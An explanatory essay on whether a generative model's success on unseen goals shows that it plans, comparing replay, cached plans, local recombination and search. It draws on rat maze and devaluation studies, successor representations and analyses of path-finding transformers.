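# Novel goals as a behavioral test of whether a generative model plans

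## What success on an unseen goal could show

A generative model learns the regularities in a set of examples and produces new examples of the same kind. The best-known ones produce text or pictures, but researchers also train them on trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of states, often with the actions between them, such as the cells a walker crosses in a maze or the joint angles of a robot arm over a few seconds. Given a start and a goal, a model trained on trajectories generates the steps between them. If the steps work even though the goal was absent from the training data, many people conclude that the model planned. Psychologists were drawing the same inference about rats in the first half of the twentieth century, and they still argue about when it holds.

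A hypothetical maze has six rooms. The entrance, A, opens onto B and D. B also leads to C, D and E, and E leads to F. A model trains on several hundred recorded walks through this maze, each labeled with the room where it ended. Some walks go A, B, C, and some go A, D. Others go D, B, E, F, and a few go A, B, E, F. No walk ended in E, so E never appeared as a goal. A tester asks for a route from A to E, and the model answers A, B, E, which is the shortest route.

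At least four mechanisms could explain success on an unseen goal. The least interesting is replay of a whole stored trajectory. Suppose the training data contains the walk A, B, E, F but never labels E as a goal. If the model reproduces that walk and the tester ends the trial when it reaches E, the model has succeeded by repeating a route from its training data.

A stored table would also succeed on an unseen goal. For each room and each goal, the table holds the next room to enter, so the entry for "in A, heading for E" holds B. Training can fill in the entries for E even though nobody set E as a goal, because walks passed through E on the way to F, and a learner can treat any room that a walk later reached as if it had been that walk's goal. Replay and the table are both forms of a cached plan, which is a solution, or a table of next steps indexed by goal, that training fixes and the model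 reads out at use. A few million network weights can hold the same information as an explicit table.

If every A, B, E, F walk is removed from the data, replay fails because no remaining walk links A to E. The model may still have learned which rooms follow which. With A and E fixed as the endpoints, the room between them must be a neighbor of both, and only B is. Filling the gap this way is local recombination, or building a new trajectory from familiar short pieces by making each fit the ones next to it, without comparing complete alternative trajectories.

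By "planned", most people mean that the model searched. Search here means computation at the time of use that produces alternatives, compares them against the goal, and keeps or revises them. A searching model would try A, B, C and discard it, try A, D, B, E and keep it for the moment, then find A, B, E and prefer it because it is shorter. Its output would be A, B, E, the same three letters that replay, the table and recombination produce.

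### Drawing a route from a distribution

Many of these generative models are conditional samplers, which draw outputs from a learned distribution restricted by a condition, such as reaching a goal. In the maze, walks through doorways are likely under the learned distribution, and walks through walls have almost no chance. If p(τ) is the probability of a trajectory τ under the model, then conditioning on a goal g means drawing from p(τ | g), the same distribution restricted to walks that reach g. The result is a typical walk to g, which need not be short, let alone the best one.

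A diffusion model draws its samples by denoising, the repeated removal of noise that turns a random array into a sample. Suppose each walk consists of 32 positions with two coordinates, 64 numbers in all. During training a program picks a walk x₀ from the data, picks a noise level t, and mixes in random numbers ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The factor ᾱ_t is close to 1 at low noise levels and close to 0 at the highest, where the walk is no longer recognizable. A network receives x_t and t and estimates ε, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To produce a new walk, the program starts with 64 random numbers. The network estimates the noise in them, and the program subtracts part of that estimate and usually adds a little new noise. It repeats these steps tens or hundreds of times. The rough shape of the walk tends to settle early in this process, and the small bends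 settle late.

The model can be given the goal in several ways. The network can receive it as an extra input throughout training. The program can also use inpainting, which fixes some entries of a sample while the model fills in the rest. After every denoising step, the program overwrites the first position with the start and the last with the goal. Diffuser, a trajectory model from 2022, fixes its endpoints this way. Another method, guidance, adds the gradient of a cost, reward or condition to each denoising step. It is based on Bayes' rule, p(τ | g) ∝ p(τ) · p(g | τ). The denoiser provides the direction toward likely walks, and the gradient of log p(g | τ) provides the direction toward walks that reach g.

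A plain denoiser does not search under the definition above, because it revises a single array and never compares it with an alternative. It does compute repeatedly at the time of use, and its intermediate arrays, viewed in sequence, look much like someone trying out a route. Guidance comes closer to search, since a score for the goal shapes each revision. A program that draws fifty routes, scores them and keeps the shortest does search, but the sampler only proposes the routes and the program around the network compares them.

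### Paying for the answer early or late

Machine learning has a pair of terms for the underlying difference. Direct optimization happens when a system meets a new situation x and works out on the spot which response a scores best:

a* = argmax over a of U(a, x)

Here U is whatever the system is trying to maximize. The usual example is tree search in chess, where the program simulates possible moves from the current position, evaluates where they lead, and picks one. With more time, it can look more moves ahead.

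Amortized optimization moves the work into training. A designer collects situations x together with good solutions y*, then adjusts the parameters φ of a function f so that it maps one to the other:

φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(y*, f_φ(x))

where L measures the error. At use, the system evaluates f on the new situation and returns the result. Amortized computation is work done once in training so that each later answer costs a fixed, small amount. The term comes from Bayesian inference, where "amortizing" means spreading the expense of training over all the cheap answers that follow.

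The two kinds of optimizer should behave differently on unfamiliar problems. Given unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to a problem, even if no one has produced it before. An amortized optimizer converges on the best description of its dataset of solutions. If every recorded walk avoided the north corridor, more training makes the model better at avoiding it. A chess program that searches needs the rules and a lot of computation, whereas a purely amortized player needs to train on something like millions of games. Many strong systems combine both approaches. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, uses learned networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a tree search to choose a move.

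The training method does not settle whether a generative model searches. Nearly any task can be described as fitting a distribution, including the task of predicting an expert planner, so learning this way does not imply that a model is only amortized. The architecture gives some reason to doubt that it searches, because a feed-forward network runs its input through a fixed number of layers, with no loop and no obvious place to grow a tree. But nobody knows what architecture direct optimization needs. Programmers write search using recurrence and branching, but the space of feed-forward networks is large enough that some may carry out an optimization in another form. For some problems, the most accurate way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem, so training for prediction could produce a solver inside the network. As a small precedent, language models have learned to fit linear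 regressions from examples in their prompt, possibly by running an iterative procedure across their layers.

A network trained to imitate goal-seeking people might search internally, or it might have learned enough heuristics to behave as if it does. A model that writes intermediate text and reads it back has a loop, even if each pass through its layers has none. So neither the training method nor purposeful-looking behavior is enough on its own to show whether a model plans. A test needs goals on which search and heuristics would lead to different behavior.

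### Three kinds of novelty

Experimenters make goals new in three main ways. The simplest, which also changes the least, is to ask for a goal that was never used as one in training, as with room E. If the training walks often pass through E, the model may have already stored the information required to answer. In that case, its answer reflects the data's coverage, meaning what share of the possible states, routes and start-goal pairs the data contains.

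A stricter version of the test holds out the pairing of start and goal. Each occurs in training, but never in the same trajectory, so the model can succeed only by stitching, or joining parts of different trajectories to reach the goal. Replay therefore can't explain success, but recombination still could. A lookup table might explain it too, since some training methods spread information about a goal backward from one trajectory to another that shares a state with it.

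A goal can also be new because it combines familiar constraints. For example, a model that has learned to reach a room, and separately to stay off wet floors, may be asked to do both, a combination that may be absent from the data even when each part is common. Success would not by itself show deliberation, because a guided sampler can achieve it by adding two gradients, one per constraint, at every denoising step. This works if each small compromise between the gradients leads toward an acceptable route. If the only acceptable route begins with a step that looks bad on both counts, the system has to look further ahead.

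How much a success tells us, then, depends on how often the rival mechanisms would have succeeded on the same test. Bayes' rule makes this exact. The odds of search against a rival, after one success, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

P(success | search) / P(success | rival)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a searching model would succeed 90% of the time on a set of held-out pairs, failing otherwise because search can run out of time or work from a faulty map. A model that replays whole trajectories would succeed 2% of the time, by luck, and a model that recombines local pieces would succeed 84% of the time. Suppose also that an observer initially considers the three equally likely.

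| Mechanism | Success rate (invented) | Likelihood ratio, search over this mechanism | Observer's belief after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 90% | 1 | 51% |
| Local recombination | 84% | 1.07 | 48% |
| Replay | 2% | 45 | 1% |

A single success on an unseen goal nearly rules out replay but barely changes the odds of search over recombination. If an observer's confidence in search rises from 33% to 51%, the whole increase comes from replay becoming less likely. More successes help slowly. Ten successes on ten goals multiply the odds of search over recombination by about 2, and only if the outcomes are independent, which they seldom are for routes through one maze. Over hundreds of goals, the average would reveal a gap between a 90% success rate for search and 84% for recombination, but nobody knows both expected rates to within the few points needed to use it.

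Changing the test gives stronger evidence. Suppose the tester builds mazes in which the pieces that fit together most easily lead into a dead end, and suppose, again with invented figures, that search still succeeds there 85% of the time while recombination drops to 10%. One success then favors search over recombination by a factor of 8.5. A stored table's success rate depends on whether training filled in the entry for the pair under test, which an experimenter can check in the data. If the entry is filled, the table succeeds nearly always, and if it is empty, the table succeeds about as often as a guess.

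Researchers can estimate each rival's success rate by building the rival. A program that returns the nearest stored walk gives an estimate for replay, and a model that sees only a few neighboring steps at a time gives one for recombination. A report of 90% success on new goals with no such comparison gives only the numerator of the ratio.

### Empty mazes and spoiled food

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace the use of success on new goals as evidence of planning to a dispute over why rats get better at mazes. Stimulus-response theorists held that practice strengthens links between what the animal senses and what it does, so that each junction comes to trigger a turn. The psychologist Edward Tolman held that the rat learns and uses a map of the maze.

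Experiments on latent learning were supposed to be decisive. Rats first explored a maze that held no food, and their error rates barely improved. Between three and eleven days in, the experimenters put food in the goal box. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) reports that these rats then did markedly better than rats that had found food there from the start without exploring first. The rats that explored had learned something useful about reaching the goal before it existed as a goal, but that they then searched a map is a further claim. Textbooks have often been careless about these experiments. *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology texts published between 1948 and 2004 and found persistent errors.

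Some of the better evidence for search came from watching rats choose. At junctions, they often hesitate and look back and forth, a behavior psychologists named vicarious trial and error. Dolan and Dayan report that rats that do this more learn better, that the behavior fades with training, and that damage to the hippocampus abolishes it. This evidence is indirect, but it concerns how the rats choose, so it supports search in a way that another correct turn would not.

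Later experimenters moved from mazes to levers, partly because they could control the stimuli better. In outcome devaluation, they make the goal less desirable instead of moving it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first such experiment, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let one group eat the pellets and injected those rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. A second group also got pellets and illness, but at separate times. All the rats could then press the lever again, but it delivered nothing. Rats that had come to associate the pellets with illness pressed less.

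The lever delivered no pellets during the test. If it had, the rats could have learned then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, the drop in pressing had to come from combining two things the rats had already learned, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are bad. A stored link from lever to pressing contains neither. The effect also depends on how much training the rats have had. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts Adams's finding that moderately trained rats respond to devaluation, while heavily trained rats go on pressing. The mechanism behind the same action in the same animal can apparently change with practice, and an observer would not see the change while the food is still good.

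Balleine and colleagues found a further complication when a change in a goal's value affected one action in a sequence before the other. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to get sucrose by using a lever and a hanging chain in sequence. Half became ill right after the sucrose session and half six hours later, too late to put them off the taste. In the next day's unrewarded test, the rats with immediate illness performed the action just before the reward less often, but performed the earlier action as often as the delayed group did. In a second experiment, the earlier action also declined after the rats had tasted the sucrose again and could discover that they now disliked it.

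An animal can fail a devaluation test for reasons other than habit. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues object to the rule that whatever is not goal-directed must be habit. An animal may keep pressing because it is confused, because it never learned which action leads to what, or because it is trying things out after the rewards stopped. A small sample can also hide a real effect. The devaluation itself may have been too weak to matter, and Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers then mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

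The evidence from people is even less consistent. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* treats the effect of overtraining as repeatedly replicated in animals and people, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to induce habits in people and failed each time. Watson and colleagues also discuss a 2021 study by Pool and colleagues with food rewards, in which about a third of the participants favored the food that was still valuable and the rest responded about equally for both foods. The group's average preference was statistically significant, so the usual analysis would have classified the whole sample as goal-directed. A model's average success rate over many goals can mislead in the same way if the model searches on a few goals and recalls the rest.

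### A stored map that needs no search

Revaluation experiments long seemed to have two possible explanations. The animal could store the long-run value of each action, which takes little computation to use but is slow to change, or it could store a model of single steps and compute an action's value when needed. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward, call the first model-free control and the second model-based control. The successor representation is intermediate between the two, and it is a serious problem for inferring search from success on new goals.

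The idea is to store, for every state, how much time one can expect to spend in every other state from there on. Let T be the table of transition probabilities, with the entry in row i and column j giving the chance of moving from state i to state j under the current way of behaving. Let r list the reward in each state, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, discount rewards that lie further ahead. The value of each state is the reward there, plus the discounted reward one step on, plus the reward two steps on, and so forth. *Reward Bases* sets out the rearrangement:

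V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr

The sum in brackets is the successor matrix M. Multiplying it by (I − γT) leaves only the identity matrix I, so M = (I − γT)⁻¹. M contains no reward term and describes only which states an agent tends to visit and how soon.

A graph with four rooms is enough to see what follows. A walker stands at a fork and can enter a passage P or a side room H. The passage leads to an inner room Q, and Q leads to a far room G. Walks end in G and in H. With γ = 0.9, M is:

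| From | P | Q | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If G holds 10 units of food and H holds 5, entering P is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and entering H is worth 5, so the walker takes the passage. If the two piles are swapped, P falls to 4.05, H rises to 10, and the walker goes to H. If instead Q, which has never held food, holds 10 units, H holds 5 and G is empty, P is worth 9 and the walker heads for Q. Only r changed between these cases, while M stayed the same. The walker made the right choice for a goal it had never pursued by doing one multiplication, without laying out or comparing routes.

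When all the reward is at a single goal, the values are that goal's column of M, which gives each room's discounted closeness to the goal. A walker who always steps to the neighboring room with the highest entry is looking up each step in a table indexed by goal. M is therefore a general cached plan that can be used for any goal that exploration covered.

Now suppose the food is back in its original places and the door between Q and G is locked. Entering P is now worth nothing, but the stored M still gives it a value of 8.1, so the walker goes into the passage and gets stuck. The walker would still choose P at the fork even if someone first carried it to Q and let it try the door. Row Q's entry for G can drop to zero at once, but row P keeps its 0.81, because the usual learning rule corrects a row only when the walker sets out from that row's room again. A system that stored T and computed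 values from it when needed would combine the new fact about the door with the old ones and go to H.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) uses this difference to sort Tolman's experiments. In latent learning, food appears only late in the experiment, which changes the rewards, and a stored successor representation still works. In a detour experiment, the experimenter blocks a passage the animal has learned to use, which changes the transitions, and the stored representation fails. Researchers had long treated both kinds of experiment as evidence of internal models, but by this analysis success at latent learning cannot show whether an animal is searching or using a good lookup table.

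Menezes and colleagues applied a version of this point in simulation. Their agents, which learned a successor representation with neural networks, spent 50 unrewarded trials in a 10 × 10 grid or a copy of Tolman's maze and then 50 trials with a reward at the goal. Once the reward appeared, these agents reached the goal sooner than agents without the unrewarded experience. Exploration that ended each time at the future reward location helped significantly more than random or misdirected exploration, which matches older findings in rats. This is because T, and so M, depends on how the agent happened to move. Any learned sampler is affected in the same way, because its training walks reflect the habits of whoever produced them. A goal that the sampler has never been given can therefore still be in a place those walks tended to reach.

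### Moved rewards and moved routes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested the distinction in people with two behavioral experiments. In the basic design, participants learned two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then saw new sequences of two stimuli, starting from the middle one. In one condition, the rewards at the ends had been swapped. In the other, the rewards stayed with their final stimuli, but each middle stimulus now led to the other sequence's final stimulus. Finally, participants chose between the two starting stimuli, which they had not seen since the change.

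The correct response in both conditions is to switch. A learner relying on stored values for the starting stimuli would not switch in either condition, because nothing had happened at those stimuli to update the values. A learner that searches through a model of single steps would switch in both. A learner using a stored successor representation would switch when the rewards moved but not when the routes changed. People switched more readily after a change in rewards than after a change in routes. They still responded somewhat to changed routes, so a pure successor representation does not fit their behavior either, and some mixture with model-based computation seems more likely.

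*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of this form and notes that researchers have traditionally taken success in either condition as a sign of model-based learning. An experimenter who had run only the condition with moved rewards would have seen people adapt from the start to a change they had never experienced, and would probably have reported that they were planning.

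Whether people use a successor representation to make choices is still disputed. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, a 2026 study of people learning their way around a small maze, compared two successor-representation models with hybrids of model-based and model-free control. The hybrids fitted the participants' choices better across all ten trials. Success on a new goal still doesn't establish that a system searches, because a system could succeed by using a successor representation even if people don't use one.

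A blocked route is an imperfect test too. Russek and colleagues describe two repairs to the successor representation. One recomputes M from stored transitions at the moment of choice, which is model-based computation. The other replays remembered transitions between episodes, while the animal is idle, to update stored quantities. With enough of this replay, the walker who learned about the lock in Q would arrive at the fork with corrected values and choose H without searching. The pause between learning and test is therefore a confound in rats and people. A generative model whose weights stay frozen during the test has no such pause, so any adjustment to a locked door has to happen while it computes its answer.

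## Transformers that find paths in a graph from two learned tables

Developers usually can't say which mechanism led a generative model to produce a correct route, but a small path-finding transformer is an exception. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what such a model should learn, then found most of it in the weights of trained models. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, predicts the next token in a sequence, and its attention layers let each prediction draw on earlier tokens.

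The task uses a graph of nodes joined by one-way edges. Each training sequence lists a source, a target and then a path between them, so a path from node 1 to node 6 through 3 and 4 reads "1 6 1 3 4 6". At test time the model receives a source and a target that were never paired in training, and it has to write the path. Any valid path counts as correct, even if it isn't the shortest. The input never includes the graph, so the model can learn the edges only from the training paths.

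### A rule that looks one step ahead

Wang and colleagues start from an algorithm that a programmer could write by hand. It needs two tables. In the adjacency matrix A, the entry A(i,k) is 1 if an edge leads from node i to node k, and 0 otherwise. In the reachability matrix R, the entry R(t,k) is 1 if some path leads from k to the target t, and every node counts as reaching itself. From the current node i, the algorithm collects every node k with

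A(i,k) = 1 and R(t,k) = 1,

picks one of them at random, moves there, and repeats until it arrives at t. With correct tables it never uses a missing edge and never enters a node that is cut off from the target. It also never works out what comes after the next node, because a single entry of R stands in for the whole remaining route.

A transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out this rule. For any graph and any error rate ε above zero, some transformer of this size writes a valid path for every reachable pair with probability at least 1 − ε. Its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the nodes inside the network, need about as many entries as the graph has nodes. The proof constructs the network. Attention goes entirely to the second token, the target, and retrieves row t of R. The feed-forward part, which processes one position at a time, stores A and retrieves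 row i. The network multiplies both rows by a large constant c and adds them. A node that passes both tests scores 2c and every other node scores at most c + 1, so nearly all of the probability falls on nodes that pass both when the network turns scores into probabilities.

### Why training leaves gaps in the second table

That such a network exists doesn't mean that training will find it. To study training, Wang and colleagues simplify the transformer until its score for the next node k is a sum of two learned weights:

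score(k) = W_M(i,k) + W_V(t,k)

W_M depends on the current node and W_V on the target, so they could come to hold A and R. Let N(i,t,k) be the number of times the training data contains a step from i to k on the way to t, let N(i,t) be the total over all k, and let p(k | i,t) be the probability the model gives to k. The slope of the training loss with respect to a reachability weight is

∂loss/∂W_V(t,k) = −Σ_i N(i,t,k) + Σ_i N(i,t) · p(k | i,t)

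Training moves each weight against its slope. If no training path to t steps into k, the first sum is zero and the second is positive, so training keeps lowering W_V(t,k). If some path does step into k, the first sum stops the weight from falling indefinitely. If t was never a target, both sums are zero and the weight stays where it started. The same argument applies to W_M and edges.

This formula doesn't depend on whether k can really reach t. Training therefore teaches observed adjacency and observed reachability. Observed adjacency is the set of edges that appear in training paths. Observed reachability is the set of pairs (t,k) for which some training path to t passed through k after leaving its source. The source doesn't count because the model never had to choose it as a next step. Training treats a true but unobserved pair the same as an impossible one. The loss is lowest when the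 model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so giving any probability to a correct step that never appears in the data raises the loss.

### Two unseen pairs

A graph with six nodes shows what this means for new goals. Its edges are 1→3, 1→5, 2→4, 3→4, 3→5 and 4→6. The training set has four paths: 2→4→6, 1→3→4, 1→5 and 3→5. Between them they use every edge, so observed adjacency is complete. Nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 can all reach 6, but the only training path to 6 steps into 4 and then into 6, so observed reachability for target 6 contains just those two nodes. Treating the learned weights as exact zeros and ones, the scores for target 6 are:

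| Next node | Observed to reach 6 | Edge from 3 | Score when standing at 3 | Edge from 1 | Score when standing at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When asked to go from 3 to 6, the model steps to 4, the only node that scores 2, and then to 6. This pair is strictly held out, since no training path contains both 3 and 6.

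When the model is asked to go from node 1 to node 6, no node scores 2, and four nodes tie at 1. Node 3 is the right choice, node 5 is a dead end, and nodes 4 and 6 would require edges that don't exist. If the model chooses among these four with equal probability, it succeeds one time in four, because it can complete the path from node 3.

Wang and colleagues describe such failures as an inability to concatenate training paths. This description is slightly too broad, because the route 3→4→6 also joins pieces of two training paths. The tables can bridge only one step, and the join at node 4 is one step from node 3 but two steps from node 1.

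### Accuracy, weights and blocks

The experiments in *ALPINE* used graphs of 100 to 500 nodes and transformers with embeddings of 120 numbers, ranging from one layer and one head to six of each. Accuracy fell as the graphs grew. Extra heads made little difference and extra layers helped slightly at most, so the limit seems to be room to store the tables more than depth. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models with embeddings of 384 numbers. These models wrote a valid path on the first attempt for more than 90% of held-out pairs at every size from 100 to 500 nodes, though they had also practiced recognizing invalid steps.

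Test pairs differ in how much help the tables give. *ALPINE* sorts them by degree, which amounts to counting blind steps, meaning steps for which no neighbor of the current node has an observed path to the target. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, measured the one-layer model on many random graphs of 100 nodes, training on 10% of the reachable pairs, plus every single edge, and testing on the rest:

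| Degree | What the training paths to this target showed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source itself, partway along a path | 92.6% |
| 1 | A neighbor of the source | 86.6% |
| 2 | Nothing useful until after one blind step | 63.8% |
| 3 or more | Nothing useful until after two or more blind steps | 30.8% |

Overall accuracy was 89.3%, so pairs that need a blind step can make up at most about 12% of the test. Reporting only this figure would be accurate but would hide the failure almost completely.

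The 64% success rate after a blind step is higher than the one in four of the small example, probably in part because a random graph with many edges often has several neighbors of the source that can reach the target, so a guess often works. With the same embedding size, accuracy on these degree-2 pairs fell as the graphs grew, from 63.0% at 100 nodes to 60.9% at 200 and 56.2% at 300.

*ALPINE* reads the tables out of a trained model by passing the embeddings of the current node and the target through the network separately and recording the scores each produces. Treating the network as two separate parts is a close approximation. In the 100- and 200-node models, nearly all attention went to the target, as the theory assumes. At 100 nodes, the large adjacency scores corresponded exactly to the graph's edges. The reachability scores were high for observed pairs, but reachable pairs that were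 unobserved scored about as low as unreachable ones.

Feng and colleagues repeated the reachability measurement and got a less clear-cut result. In 13 of 15 combinations of network and graph size, the average score of true but unobserved pairs was closer to that of observed pairs than to that of impossible ones. So the weights contain some true reachability that no training path showed, which the simplified theory doesn't account for.

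Wang and colleagues also tried Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a player rearranges stacked blocks one at a time. Four blocks have 73 possible arrangements, which are the nodes of the graph, and each legal move is an edge. The researchers trained on 80% of the pairs, using 50,000 sequences, and all the models reached nearly 100% on the rest. The weights again held the adjacency table. In 24 of the arrangements, all four blocks form a single tower, which a path can leave only by the way it came in. Because the training paths never repeated a node, none passed through a tower, and the reachability weights for those 24 arrangements were noticeably low.

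This success gives little evidence about blind steps, because the Blocksworld test contained no pair of degree 2 or higher. Zhong and colleagues used the same 73 arrangements with much less data: all the single moves, plus 100 paths of each length from two to six. Next-token training reached only 45.6%, rising to 77.9% with 500 paths of each length. Since the puzzle was the same, the near-perfect score seems to depend a lot on the training data's coverage.

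### Filling in the missing entries

Later work mostly tries to teach the model the reachability relations it is missing. Zhong and colleagues trained the network to predict the node two steps ahead as well as the next one. They added a matrix, the transfer layer, that converts scores for the next node into scores for the one after. To do this well, the layer has to learn which nodes are neighbors. Training then uses its errors to adjust the reachability weights.

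The six-node graph shows how this works if we add a node 7 and make 7→2→4→6 the training path to 6. At node 7 with target 6, the model must predict that node 4 comes two steps later. Training raises the reachability weight of every node that the transfer layer links to 4, which includes both 2 and 3, even though 3 wasn't on the path. The weights now record that 3 leads to 6, so the model can find a path from 1 to 6. The same update also slightly strengthens an edge from 7 to 3 that doesn't exist. In a simplified 100-node model, reachability weights averaged 0.63 for observed pairs and 0.34 for pairs that only the two-step loss could teach. The weights of the false edges averaged 0.16, compared with 1.90 for real ones.

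The gains in accuracy were moderate. Plain two-token training raised degree-2 accuracy from 63.8% to 66.4%. The best two-token version, which also gave the transfer layer the true next node during training, reached 72.6% on degree 2 and 43.8% on degree 3 or more. At 300 nodes, plain two-token training did worse than the baseline with the original embedding size (50.1% against 56.2%) and beat it only with larger embeddings.

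Reinforcement learning can in principle complete the table. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analyze Q-learning, which trains the score of a step to match its immediate reward plus the best score available afterward. With a reward for arrival at the target and a penalty for missing edges, the scores converge to A(i,k) + R(t,k) − 1, where A and R are the true tables rather than the observed ones. The proof assumes that training keeps trying every combination of target, current node and next node, so none is new by the end. Their experiments did hold out pairs, however, and Q-learning beat policy gradient, a more common form of reinforcement learning, on those pairs. A model with complete tables would find a path for every reachable pair just by looking up each next step.

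*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports the result that is hardest to explain with the two-table account. Its graphs have one root and many separate arms of equal length. A transformer memorized all the edges, in both directions, and learned the correct first step from the root toward the ends of 75% of the arms. It was then given the end of an arm from the other 25% and had to produce the first step. The arms were 6 to 10 steps long and the graphs had up to 50,000 nodes, yet accuracy was as high as 100%. Under the argument from observed reachability, the model would have had to guess among all the arms.

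The embeddings explain this. Training places the nodes of one arm close together, even when it uses only single edges, so the model can choose the neighbor of the root that lies nearest to the goal. Models failed when their embeddings were frozen. The proof in *ALPINE* gives every node a separate coordinate, which rules out such closeness, so its limit need not hold for a network that learns its embeddings. This might also explain the extra reachability that Feng and colleagues found. Training fixes how close each node is to each goal, much as in the successor representation, and the model reads that off in one step, so it still isn't searching.

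Feng and colleagues instead left the table incomplete. They taught the model to write an abort token after stepping along a missing edge, and a small program around the model discarded the attempt and started again. With the wider embeddings, this returned valid paths for 98.9% to 99.7% of pairs. Ordinary models, which could retry only when a path ended at the wrong node, did so for 95.0% to 98.3%. If each attempt succeeds with probability π, the chance of success within K attempts is 1 − (1 − π)^K. For the pair 1 and 6 in the small graph, where π is one in four, the chance of success within ten attempts would be 94% with perfect error detection. The combined system performs a crude search, since it produces alternatives and rejects bad ones, but the network chooses each step as before.

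### Graphs that arrive in the prompt

A model can't have stored a table for a graph it has never seen. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts a new star-shaped graph in every prompt, with two arms leaving the start and the goal at the end of one of them. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy, which is chance, while two-token training reached 100% with half a million examples. In a small version of the model, the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the node before it, so the network worked backward. It therefore computed the path at the time of use, but it had no alternative routes to compare, because each node in a star has only one predecessor on the way back.

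*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers learn the star task perfectly when they also have to predict the description of the graph. The coin-flip result therefore doesn't show that next-token training is incapable of learning the task.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gets closer to full search. It constructs a multi-layer transformer that chooses the next node in a depth-first search, a procedure that follows one branch and backs up when the branch fails. A node qualifies if an edge leads to it, if it lies within a fixed number of steps of the goal, and if the search hasn't visited it yet. The first two conditions resemble those in *ALPINE*, but the network computes them from the prompt. The record of visited nodes is new, and it lets the procedure abandon a branch without returning to it.

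### Is reading a reachability table a form of planning?

Researchers understand the main mechanism in *ALPINE* in some detail. It finds paths for most unseen pairs, including some whose source and target never shared a training path, without laying out a second route or choosing one route over another. Success on a new pair is therefore not evidence that the model searched.

Some of the researchers involved would still call it planning. *ALPINE* describes the trained model as using its tables "just as what a human would do", and Zhong and colleagues write that its choice of next node "correctly reflects the essence of path planning". They have a point, because the model compares every possible next node with the goal before it moves. At node 3 of the small graph, it enters node 5 if the target is 5 and avoids it if the target is 6, because of where each node leads. A reachability table also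 summarizes what lies ahead, so checking it at every step keeps a path out of dead ends that are many steps away.

An internet router does much the same when it looks up a packet's destination and forwards the packet to the next machine. An engineer who said that the network plans its routes would mostly mean the process that computed the router's table. In *ALPINE*, a program with access to the whole graph produced the training paths, and training condensed them into weights. Huang and colleagues define planning as anticipating future steps and computing a global solution before producing any output. A model that works out only its next node doesn't meet that definition. "Rudimentary planning" is a fair label if it means choosing steps by where they lead, but people who say that a model planned its way to a new goal usually mean more.

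The difference matters when the graph changes, as it did for the walker and the locked door. Removing the edge from 4 to 6 requires one correction to the adjacency table, but for target 6 alone it requires four corrections to the complete reachability table, one for each of nodes 1 to 4.

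## Joining pieces of separate maze trajectories

The path-finding transformers learned to output the step that had led to a given target in their training paths. Researchers in reinforcement learning use nearly the same recipe to control simulated robots from recorded data. Outcome-conditioned imitation trains a model to output the action that preceded a given outcome. The outcome can be a goal, such as a spot in a maze, or a return, which is the total reward over the rest of the trajectory. To make a training example, a program picks a recorded state s and action a, then picks a state from later in the same trajectory and labels it the goal g. Training adjusts the policy π, which gives the probability of each action, to raise the average of

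log π(a | s, g)

The recorded action counts as correct simply because g came later, even if the action was a detour.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a transformer that predicts the next action from the return still to be collected, the state and the action at each recent time step. The user sets a high target return at the start, and a program subtracts each reward from this target as it arrives. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) used a plain two-layer network that receives a goal or a desired reward. In every set of tasks tested, it was competitive with much more complex methods, including some based on temporal-difference learning, which trains the estimated value of a state partly on the estimated value of the next one.

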